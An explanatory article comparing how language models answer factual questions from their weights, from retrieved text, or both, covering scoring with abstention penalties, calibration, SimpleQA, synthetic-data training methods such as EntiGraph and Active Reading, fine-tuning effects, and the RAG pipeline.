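# Answering factual questions from model weights, from retrieved text, or from both

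## Three ways to answer a question, and how answers are scored

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The facts in its answer may come from its weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine which token comes next. They may also come from documents that a separate program retrieves when the question arrives and passes to the model with it. Many current systems use both sources. Researchers still disagree about which arrangement gets more answers right, and about which makes a model more likely to say "I don't know" when it has no better answer. A gain in one can come with a loss in the other.

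### One question, three routes

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use the example of asking which well-known band gave its first concert at the Boardwalk club. The correct answer is Oasis.

In "closed-book answering", a model receives only the question and answers from its weights. Anything it can recall about the club comes from pretraining. At each point in an enormous body of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. If enough pages mention that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, the model learns to assign a higher probability to "Oasis" after text that leads up to the name. The weights contain no entry for the band that anyone could look up or correct. Researchers call facts that a model can recall in this way parametric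 knowledge, because weights are also called parameters.

Developers can also train the weights further on a chosen subject. Continued pretraining repeats next-token training on new text, such as a company's manuals or last month's news. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions paired with the desired answers, and mostly shapes how a model responds. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* that supervised fine-tuning does not necessarily teach new facts, and they chose continued pretraining when they tried to add knowledge. Any further training can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the new adjustments damage older knowledge. Developers usually make smaller adjustments at each step to limit this damage.

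Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, does not change the model's weights. In the recipe that Ovadia and colleagues describe, an embedding model converts each document in a collection into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar topics get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way. A program called the retriever compares the question's list with the stored ones, selects the few documents that match most closely and pastes them ahead of the question in the prompt, which is the full text that the model receives. For the Boardwalk question, the prompt might open with three paragraphs on Manchester music venues, one of which names Oasis. The model can then look for the answer in the text instead of relying on memory. A web search engine can also serve as the retriever.

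A hybrid system uses both sources. In some designs, developers train the model on the subject and also give it retrieved passages. In others, the system chooses a source for each question. It might answer "Oasis" from memory but use a search engine to find that night's support act.

Ovadia and colleagues compare the options to three students taking an exam on an unfamiliar subject. One has the textbook only during the exam (retrieval), another studied it beforehand (further training), and the third lost access to it when the exam was announced (the untouched model). A hybrid system would be a fourth student who has studied the textbook and can also open it during the exam.

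### Where wrong answers come from

Suppose the model answers "The Stone Roses". The model may never have learned the fact about Oasis, because its training text mentioned it too rarely or not at all. Or the fact may be in the weights, but the model failed to recall it. In a system with retrieval, the retriever may have returned pages about the boardwalk in Atlantic City, or it may have found the right page and the model picked the wrong band from it.

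A model's failure to answer correctly looks the same whether it never learned the fact or learned it but can't recall it. Calderon and colleagues separate the two cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the article's text up to the missing name and had it either finish the sentence or answer a direct question placed at that point. To test recall, they asked it four ordinary questions about the fact without the article, two in each direction (where Oasis first played, and who first played at the Boardwalk). The strongest of their 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. When the models could "think", meaning generate working text before the answer, they still failed to recall 11–12%.

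The two criteria widen that gap somewhat, because success on either storage task counted as storage, whereas recall required success on all four questions. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so the share of facts never learned would presumably be much higher for a firm's internal documents. Still, *Inside-Out* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a different method. In three models, a score computed from internal states ranked candidate answers more accurately than any score based on outputs, by an average relative gap of 40%.

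A model can misread evidence that is in its prompt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1.

Some questions can't be answered as asked. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, for example, nobody can work out the dose without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects thousands of such questions, including some whose answer no one has established and some that rest on a false premise. A response counts as abstention if it refrains from answering directly, whether by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing.

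A model with a search engine can answer a question about an event after its training ended, because the information is publicly available, so abstaining is only a fallback. For the question about the dog's weight, abstaining is the best available response, because a web search won't find the answer.

### Accuracy, abstention and F1

Most of the tests in this field sort each response into right, wrong or abstained. Four measures follow from the counts:

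- Accuracy = right ÷ all questions
- Abstention rate = abstained ÷ all questions
- Attempted accuracy = right ÷ (right + wrong)
- F1 = 2 × accuracy × attempted accuracy ÷ (accuracy + attempted accuracy)

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot earn a high F1 by answering one easy question and abstaining on the rest. Here is an invented test of 100 questions:

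| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 45 |
| Wrong | 40 | 15 |
| Abstained | 10 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Abstention rate | 10% | 40% |
| Attempted accuracy | 56% | 75% |
| F1 | 53% | 56% |

A has higher accuracy, and B has much higher attempted accuracy. Which system is better depends on what the user loses when an answer is wrong.

"Hallucination rate" needs care because its denominator varies. System A is wrong on 40% of all questions and on 44% of those it attempts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully right, to measure how often a model answers when it lacks the fact. By that definition, A's rate is 80% (40 of 50) and B's is 27% (15 of 55).

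### When an answer is worth the risk

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer, where λ is the size of the penalty.

Let p be the chance that a particular answer is right. Answering then has an expected score of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p).

Abstaining scores 0 for certain. Answering pays when p − λ(1 − p) is above 0, which rearranges to p(1 + λ) > λ, and so to

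p > λ/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the system should answer only if it is more likely right than wrong. At λ = 3 it needs a 75% chance, and at λ = 9 a 90% chance. At λ = 0, which is ordinary accuracy, the threshold is zero and any guess is worth making, a fact with consequences for how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues run the same rule in the other direction. They pick a confidence threshold t, set the penalty at t/(1 − t), and propose printing both in the test's instructions so that every model faces the same known stakes. (Their worked example gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but the formula yields 3.)

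On the invented test, A scores 50 − 40λ and B scores 45 − 15λ. The scores are equal when 25λ = 5, so B overtakes A once λ exceeds 0.2. A mild penalty, a fifth of the value of a right answer, is enough to erase A's lead because A attempted 30 more questions than B but got only 5 more right and 25 more wrong. Those extra attempts succeeded one time in six, which is the break-even rate at λ = 0.2.

With λ = 1, B leads 30 points to 10. When λ is above 3, both systems score below zero, so a program that abstained on every question would beat them. Jackson and colleagues, who set λ to 1 in their index, acknowledge that a model that never answered would have come fourth among the 36 they tested.

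F1 also has a threshold for guessing, though a less visible one. In counts, it equals 2 × right ÷ (2 × right + 2 × wrong + abstained). Turning one abstention into an attempt adds 1 to the denominator either way, and adds 2 to the numerator if the answer is right. A guess therefore raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. System B, with an F1 of 56%, would gain from any guess with more than a 28% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues warn more loosely that guessing always helps F1 when the model is more than 50% sure. Someone who needs answers to be 90% reliable should therefore not choose a system by its F1.

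### Confidence and calibration

The threshold rule works only if the system can estimate fairly accurately how likely it is to be right. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are right. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they had models state their confidence as a percentage with each answer, and found that the models consistently overstated it. Second, they asked a model each question 100 times and compared the frequency of its most common answer with that answer's accuracy. OpenAI's o1-preview did well on the second measure, with frequency and accuracy roughly equal.

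Calibration alone does not make a model's confidence useful. A model that gets half of its answers right and gives every answer 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help decide which questions to skip. The Brier score also reflects how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. The model above scores 0.25. A second model might also get half of its answers right, but give 90% confidence to one half of its answers, of which 90% are right, and 10% to the other half, of which 10% are right. This model is also calibrated, but it scores 0.09 because its confidence is higher for the answers that are more likely to be right.

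### SimpleQA and the grading of short answers

Much of the evidence on answering from model weights comes from SimpleQA, a test that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI. It has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question had to have a single answer that was available by the end of 2023 and would not change over time. The question writers checked each question against four responses from OpenAI models and kept it only if at least one response was wrong. A second person then answered it independently, and it stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. Wei and colleagues estimate from a further check of 1,000 questions that about 3% of the set is faulty.

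A second language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, using the question and the reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with the grader on two. Spotting abstention across more varied material is harder. Kirichenko and colleagues report that the grader in AbstentionBench, a much smaller model, reached 88% accuracy against human labels. A 12% error rate could hide a small difference between two systems.

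In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions. They found heavy repetition in the original, including 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They removed near-duplicates and questions with conflicting sources, evened out the topics, and kept the questions that three leading models of the time had found harder. Scores on either version therefore measure performance on obscure facts that some models had already got wrong, and are a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions.

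Haas and colleagues also rewrote the grader's instructions to allow a margin for numerical answers. Under the old instructions, a figure of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 counted as wrong because the reference figure was 2,111,578. A response that lists several candidates without settling on one now counts as not attempted instead of wrong. This second change can raise a model's attempted accuracy and abstention rate even if the model is unchanged.

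Two real models in their results correspond to systems A and B. GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the questions correctly and abstained on 3.0%. Claude Opus 4 answered only 19.2% correctly but abstained on 64.5%, and its attempted accuracy was 54.1%, against 35.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o has the higher F1, 34.9 against 28.3, but with a penalty λ for wrong answers, Claude Opus 4 scores higher once λ exceeds about 0.33. Current models show the same split. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition of the index with λ = 1, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score at 54, against 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

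How much a model abstains also depends on the prompt. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a separate run of the same 1,000 questions, ranks models by plain accuracy. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began adding a line that describes the exercise as a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. This change makes the test a better measure of what is in the weights, since a cautious model no longer appears ignorant. However, the results no longer show when a model would have abstained, and scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

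Both versions of SimpleQA are meant for models without search. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools score nearly perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, which is unsurprising because the answers came from web pages. Other tests, such as Google's FACTS Grounding, supply the text and measure how closely a model's answer follows it.

Scores on short questions may also overstate how accurate a model is in longer answers. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions on their own and as parts of longer requests. The answers often differed. For example, a model could give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life.

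## The case for answering from the weights

Most question-answering systems before 2020 searched for a relevant text and took the answer from it. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) instead fine-tuned T5 on questions and answers, then asked it new questions without giving it any text to consult. T5 is a Google model that had already learned to fill gaps in sentences from web pages, such as "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882".

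Accuracy rose with every increase in model size. On WebQuestions, a set of real web queries, it rose from 27.9% for a model with 220 million weights to 37.2% for one with 11 billion. A variant of the largest model, also trained to fill in names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, reached 42.8%, compared with 42.4% for the best retrieval system of the time. On two other tests, retrieval still led by about six points.

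The marking also understated T5's accuracy, because an answer counted only if it matched the reference wording. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers marked wrong on one test and found that 40 were right and 17 more were to questions with no fixed answer. Adjusting for this raised their estimate of T5's accuracy on that test to 57.8%. The same marking understates the accuracy of retrieval systems too, though probably by less, since they copy their answers from a text.

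The paper acknowledged drawbacks that critics still raise. T5 produced plausible wrong answers when it was unsure, and nobody could trace an answer to a source. Its developers could neither guarantee that training had stored a particular fact nor remove one later.

### Why leave retrieval out

Answering from the weights avoids the risk of retrieving the wrong page. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) adds that retrieval limits each answer to the few passages that fit in the prompt and uses up prompt space on every question. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) points out that an index needs storage, long prompts need extra memory and computation, and users have to wait for the lookup.

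Answering from the weights is also more private than searching the web. A hospital can run a model on its own computers and answer questions without sending queries anywhere. A retriever that searches documents on the same computers is just as private.

Supporters also hope that a model can relate facts more freely when all of them are in its weights. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a collection that included articles by the journalist David Plotz on American dentistry and on the film *Fight Club*. When asked to compare Plotz's commentary on the two subjects, the model did so from memory, although no training passage had discussed the two articles together. This is only one good answer, and broader tests of combining newly learned facts have given mixed results.

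### How a fact enters the weights

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." After "on", the model might give "October" a probability of 8%. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises that probability, and does the same for "2" and the tokens after it. This makes the model slightly more likely to produce the date after the name.

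Training on other text then partly undoes the gain. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that each encounter with a fact raises the probability the model assigns to it, and that this gain then fades along a power law, quickly at first and more slowly later. The model therefore retains a fact only if it sees it again often enough to offset the fading. Exact copies are a poor way to provide this repetition, because models trained on duplicated text forgot faster.

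Models seem to store much of their knowledge in their feed-forward layers, one of their main components. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises research that describes these layers as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the text so far (the key) triggers an output that favours certain next tokens (the value). A stored fact is useful only if its key is something a question will contain.

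Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how easily this goes wrong. They invented 100,000 people and generated a six-sentence biography of each, giving the person's birthday, home town, university, subject, employer and place of work, always in that order. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked them about the other half. The models could recite the biographies but answered almost none of the questions, whatever their size and however long they trained. Accuracy rose steeply when the training text included several differently worded biographies of each person, or when the sentences were shuffled.

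The fixed order explains the failure. By the time the model has to predict Forger's employer, it has already read her birthday, home town, university and subject. It can link "Meta Platforms" to all of those details together, which works during training but fails when a question supplies only the name. Shuffling and rewording the sentences leaves the name as the only thing that reliably comes before the employer, so training attaches the employer to the name. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by examining each model's internal state after it had read only the name. After varied training, a nearly linear formula could recover the other facts from that state. Without the variety, the facts were spread over the rest of the biography.

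Practice questions also help. When the original training mixed the biographies with questions about half the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Training on several varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one.

A model's weights usually have enough space for a small collection. A later part of the series *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates that a model can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. But *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorising all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, would take about 1,000 billion weights and 100 passes through the data.

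### EntiGraph

A company manual or an obscure article usually states each fact only once, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed under that condition. Yang and colleagues add variety by having another language model write more text about the document. Their method, EntiGraph, first asks that model to list the people, places and concepts in the document. It then gives the model the document again with two or three items from the list and asks how they relate. For a linear algebra textbook, the model would write one passage on vectors and linear spaces, another on vectors and matrix decomposition, and so on for other pairs and triplets.

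They tried this on 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, which GPT-4 Turbo expanded into 455 million. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on the new text, adding some general text to limit forgetting. They tested the model on 4,609 four-option questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and added the title and author so that each question made sense without the article.

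Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Continued pretraining on the original articles made the model worse, and simple rephrasing helped much less as the volume of text grew.

The untrained model scored 60.4% with retrieval, so retrieval added 20.9 points and EntiGraph added 16.7, or 80% as much. But that ratio depends on the model being a weak reader. The retriever found the right article 99.6% of the time, so the model had the right source for nearly all of the questions it got wrong. GPT-4 gained almost 35 points, from 51.3% to 86.1%, when it had the article in its prompt, and EntiGraph's 16.7 points would look much smaller next to a gain of that size.

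It may seem odd that rewriting helps at all, since it adds no facts. Yang and colleagues offer a simplified mathematical explanation. They treat the collection as a set of entities with links between some of them, and assume that a model learns only the links it sees in training. If one page links A to B and another links B to C, a model that trains on those pages won't learn how A relates to C. A synthetic passage about A and C supplies that link. After t passages, the share of all possible links that the model has learned is roughly

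p + C × (1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − a(k))^t).

Here p is the share of links that the original documents state, and C is the share that a reader could work out by following chains of stated links. The sum runs over groups of links, where μ(k) is the proportion in group k and a(k) is the chance that any one passage covers a particular link in that group. So (1 − a(k))^t is the chance that the link is still missing after t passages. Links that lie on many chains turn up sooner than the others, so each further million tokens adds less. The curve closely fits the accuracy that Yang and colleagues measured up to 455 million tokens. It has a ceiling because rewriting can't supply a fact that doesn't follow from the originals.

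### Active Reading

EntiGraph prompts for the same kind of passage every time. Lin and colleagues instead have the model read each document and propose ways to study it, such as putting the events on a timeline, writing quiz questions or drawing an analogy. The model then applies each strategy separately, and the results become its training text. In one version, the model is also told what kind of test to expect and first writes questions that might appear on it.

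The main test used 3,449 SimpleQA questions whose sources include a Wikipedia page. Lin and colleagues collected those pages, generated about 4 billion words from them with each method, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on that text. They did the same with company filings for FinanceBench, a test of financial questions.

| Training text | SimpleQA subset | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all |
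|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, test unknown | 63.3% | 66.2% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test known | 66.3% | 61.5% | 25.2% |
| None, but right document in prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% | 44.4% |

On the SimpleQA subset, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did when given the right page. As with EntiGraph, the model reading the page was weak, but a 70-billion-weight model given the page scored 90.6%. On FinanceBench, which includes questions that need calculation or reasoning, giving the model the document worked far better than training on it. Lin and colleagues concede that a substantial gap to retrieval remains.

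In a check of 100 questions, every method's text covered most of the answers once there was enough of it. Synthetic questions covered the most, but Active Reading still worked better. Its text was less repetitive, which fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation.

The 66% also depended on training on a very small collection. The pages behind the questions make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added 16 times as many other pages, accuracy dropped substantially. They recovered it by making larger adjustments to the weights at each step and mixing in much more general text.

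The weaker intermediate models gave well-formed but wrong answers. One answered that Geoffrey Hinton won the 2010 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award. Hinton won it in a different year, and his name appears in the document the model had learned from. Partial learning can evidently lead a model to give a plausible name when it should abstain.

Finally, they applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles, which produced 1 trillion tokens. They trained the 8-billion-weight model on these tokens four times, along with an equal amount of general text. Its score on the full SimpleQA test rose from 7.3% to 23.5%, above the 17.1% of a Meta model with 405 billion weights. On Natural Questions, whose questions are closer to what people usually ask, its score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%.

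### Simpler and stronger recipes in 2026

In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the custom strategies with seven fixed prompts for generating texts such as a case study, a teacher's explanation or a discussion between two readers. They used these to expand 200 Wikipedia passages into 4,000 times as much text. After training on that text, Alibaba's small open model Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 91.3% of questions about the passages from memory, compared with 91.4% for the same model without this training but with the passages in its prompt.

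Plain rephrasing at the same volume reached 86.9%, so the amount of text accounts for much of the accuracy on short, simple passages. The choice of method mattered more on QuALITY's long articles, where SPA scored 57.0%, synthetic questions 52.3% and Active Reading 51.8%. Active Reading's lead over synthetic questions evidently doesn't hold for every kind of document.

Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Mixed Training* that synthetic questions and synthetic documents each stop helping after a while when used alone, but an equal mix kept improving accuracy up to 700 million tokens. Questions about medical records also helped a model learn from documents about fictional stories, which suggests that practice questions partly train a general skill of recalling what the model has read. Models trained this way and answering from memory beat the same models without this training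 but with retrieval in five of six comparisons. Larger models needed less text to match retrieval. By the fitted curves, a model with 14 billion weights would match it after 102 times the original volume of text, and one with 1.7 billion after 813 times.

Generating and learning so much text takes computation up front. Han and colleagues estimate that their most compute-intensive run took 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip at its theoretical top speed. If retrieval adds 4,000 tokens to each prompt, an 8-billion-weight model uses about 2 × 8 billion × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10¹³ operations to read them, so the training would save as much computation as it used after roughly two million questions. At a thousand questions a day that takes more than five years, by which time many collections will have changed. Saving computation is therefore a reason to answer from the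 weights in busy systems with stable documents, though a shorter wait for each answer may matter to anyone.

Cheaper training would shift that balance. *KItCAT* (2026) reports a method that corrupts part of the training input. This gives some of the benefit of paraphrases without having to generate them, and combining the two works better than using paraphrases alone.

### Objections from fine-tuning

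A developer who wants to add a few hundred facts is more likely to use a commercial fine-tuning service than to generate millions of tokens. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested three OpenAI models and two Google models through the companies' fine-tuning services. The training questions covered recent news, invented people, changed medical guidelines and renamed functions in a code library.

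After 30 passes through the questions on news and people, the OpenAI models could repeat the answers almost perfectly, but they did much worse when the questions changed. Across all five models, accuracy on reworded or derived questions averaged 37% for new facts and 19% for updated ones. The Google models lowered these averages because they learned even the original answers poorly. No model got better at identifying which of two invented people was heavier, although the training had covered both people's body weights. All the models also did poorly when Wu and colleagues moved the date in some news questions into the future, where the correct response was to decline to answer.

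Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can also damage its knowledge of old ones. They first sorted questions by whether PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, already knew the answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 responses were wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

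The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to give answers it already knew. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the unknown facts did almost no harm, largely because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A linear formula described the pattern well:

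accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples).

The drop was largest when every training example was unknown. On test facts that PaLM 2-S reliably got right before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 95.6% at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Training on one type of question, such as where a place is, also somewhat reduced accuracy on other types, such as who founded a company.

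Gekhman and colleagues suspect that the model learns to give answers it has no basis for. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts, which suggests another possible mechanism. Gekhman and colleagues recommend stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the training set. Both remedies work by keeping new facts out of the model, so they don't help a developer who wants to add them.

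Fine-tuning adds some kinds of information to a model more easily than others. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, ran about 4,000 fine-tuning experiments on Google's Gemini 1.5 models. When they taught a model ten tones of voice, another model could identify the right tone in 96.3% of the responses. When they taught a model facts from 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, it correctly answered only 11% of questions such as what heat index a town in the Philippines had recorded on a given day.

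Zhao and colleagues then varied the conditions to see what accounted for the gap. It made little difference whether a fact concerned the real world or a character the model was supposed to play. Format mattered a great deal, with question-and-answer pairs among the most effective and encyclopedia-style articles among the least. Models retained numbers less well than categories. They were also poor at using new facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar problems.

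A model that has learned "A is B" can also fail to answer when the question starts from B and asks for A, which is known as the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could then supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time.

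### Is thin training data to blame?

Supporters reply that these failures come from training text with too little about each fact, and that weights can store facts well. The experiments don't rule this out. Gekhman and colleagues presented each new fact as one question with one answer, repeated up to 50 times, and the main runs in *FineTuneBench* were similar. Zhao and colleagues chose small datasets and expected different results from much larger-scale training.

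The best evidence for the reply is the Active Reading table. Every trained version used the same model and source documents, and differed only in the text that Lin and colleagues generated from those documents. Accuracy on the SimpleQA subset rose from 16% to 66%, so the weights had room for those facts, but training on repeated copies of the originals had not stored them in a usable form. *Data Quality over Capacity* reports a similar result on a smaller scale. For 15 documents, better selection of training data added 28 points, more than any change to the model's design.

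The reversal curse also fits this reply, but it shows how varied the training text must be. Berglund and colleagues had included 30 paraphrases of each fact, but all were in the original order, and they didn't help models answer reversed questions. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed and its names kept intact. Those models did far better on reversed questions. So a developer can fix the problem by changing the training text, provided the text presents each fact in every direction a question might take.

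The case for answering from the weights is weaker when questions require reasoning with new facts. Zhao and colleagues found this reasoning weak even after controlling for the amount of information and paraphrasing, and the gap on FinanceBench persisted after 4 billion words of varied text. In Tang and colleagues' tests, two models scored 86.6% and 88.4% on questions that draw on several news articles, but they had scored 60.9% and 73.2% before training on the articles, which suggests that many of the questions are guessable.

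It is also unclear whether varied text prevents the hallucinations that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Yang and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they asked models for longer summaries of articles from memory. The EntiGraph model added more of the important points with only a few more false claims, whereas a model trained on the original articles added mostly false claims. But the EntiGraph model had studied the articles it summarized, and Gekhman and colleagues found the harm in answers about everything else, so a fair test would have to measure those answers. Han and colleagues mix in general text, which protects some older knowledge, but they still list forgetting as a problem that needs more work.

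Better training text helps even less with facts that change. If a shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30, it has to generate many statements of the new rule and train the model on them, and it still can't rule out the model giving a customer the old figure.

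## The case for answering from retrieved text

A system that answers from retrieved text can take in new facts without retraining. If a shop shortens its returns period, someone edits the policy page, the system indexes the new version in place of the old one, and the next customer who asks gets the new rule. The system can also show the customer the page so they can check the answer. Because the model reads a fact when it needs it, the fact doesn't have to appear in training often enough for the model to remember it.

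In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the paper that introduced the term RAG, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) tested how well they could update a system's answers by replacing the text it searches. They listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed holders between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" With a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly. With a 2018 copy and the same weights, it named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. When the copy and the leaders were from different years, accuracy was 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other, so the answers evidently came from the retrieved text much more than from the weights.

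The index is ordinary text that people can read and edit. This addresses two of the drawbacks Roberts and colleagues acknowledged in T5, whose developers could not trace an answer to a source or remove a particular fact.

### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a customer asks, "Can I still send back boots I bought five weeks ago?"

Before the question arrives, the system splits the shop's documents into passages, because the one relevant sentence would be hard to find in a whole manual. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Short passages are easier to match to a question, but a split in the wrong place can separate a rule from the heading that shows which goods it covers. The system then stores each passage's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, in an index.

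To compare the question's list with a passage's, the system computes their dot product by multiplying the lists number by number and adding the results. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (0.9, 0.2) and a passage on returns is (0.8, 0.1), the score is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. A passage on boot care at (0.1, 0.9) scores only 0.27. In a large index, the system uses an approximate search that skips most of the passages and occasionally misses a good one.

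Older search methods such as BM25 score passages by the words they share with the question. On Natural Questions, Lewis and colleagues got 44.0% of answers right when they retrieved passages using embeddings and 31.8% when they used BM25. BM25 was slightly better on a fact-checking test, perhaps because the test's claims mostly concern named people and things.

Many systems then rerank the best matches. The embedding model's comparison is rough because it processed the question and the passages separately. A reranker processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair, which is more precise but too slow for the whole collection. Here, the reranker might move the passage on return deadlines above one on printing a returns label.

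The system pastes the top few passages into the prompt with the question. The model reads that customers have 30 days, works out that five weeks is 35 days, and answers that it is too late, with a link to the policy. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) labelled each search result with its source, date and title, and sorted the results from oldest to newest so that the most recent was closest to the question.

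Newer systems can search and read several times before answering. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) compares models using a set-up in which the model chooses at each step whether to search, open a page or answer, with a limit of five searches and five pages.

### The original RAG formula

In the 2020 system, the model read each retrieved passage separately, and the system combined the results. For a question x, a possible answer y and retrieved passages z, the probability of the answer is approximately

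p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z).

The sum runs over the top few passages, usually five or ten during training. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight the retriever gives a passage, which grows exponentially with the dot product. The second factor is the probability the model assigns to the answer given that passage, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

Say the shop forgot to delete its old policy, and the retriever returns three passages. These numbers are invented:

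| Passage | Weight | Probability of "no" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy (30 days) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Old policy (60 days) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Delivery times | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

"No" gets a total probability of 0.62, which leaves 0.38 for "yes".

Training on questions and answers also improves retrieval, because the retriever's weights are part of the formula. If a passage makes the right answer more probable, training adjusts the question's embedding to give that passage more weight. Nobody has to label the correct passage at this stage, although Lewis and colleagues started from a retriever that had been trained with such labels. They kept the passage embeddings fixed because changing them would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly.

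In a second version, the system repeats the sum for every token, so one answer can draw on several passages. When it wrote about Hemingway, one passage had the most influence at the start of the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another at the start of *The Sun Also Rises*. After the first word of each title, no passage had much influence, because the model could finish the title from memory. A linked source therefore shows what the model was given to read, but the model may not have relied on it.

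Current systems usually drop the sum. In the recipe that Ovadia and colleagues describe, the model reads the top K passages and the question together:

p(y | z₁, …, z_K, x).

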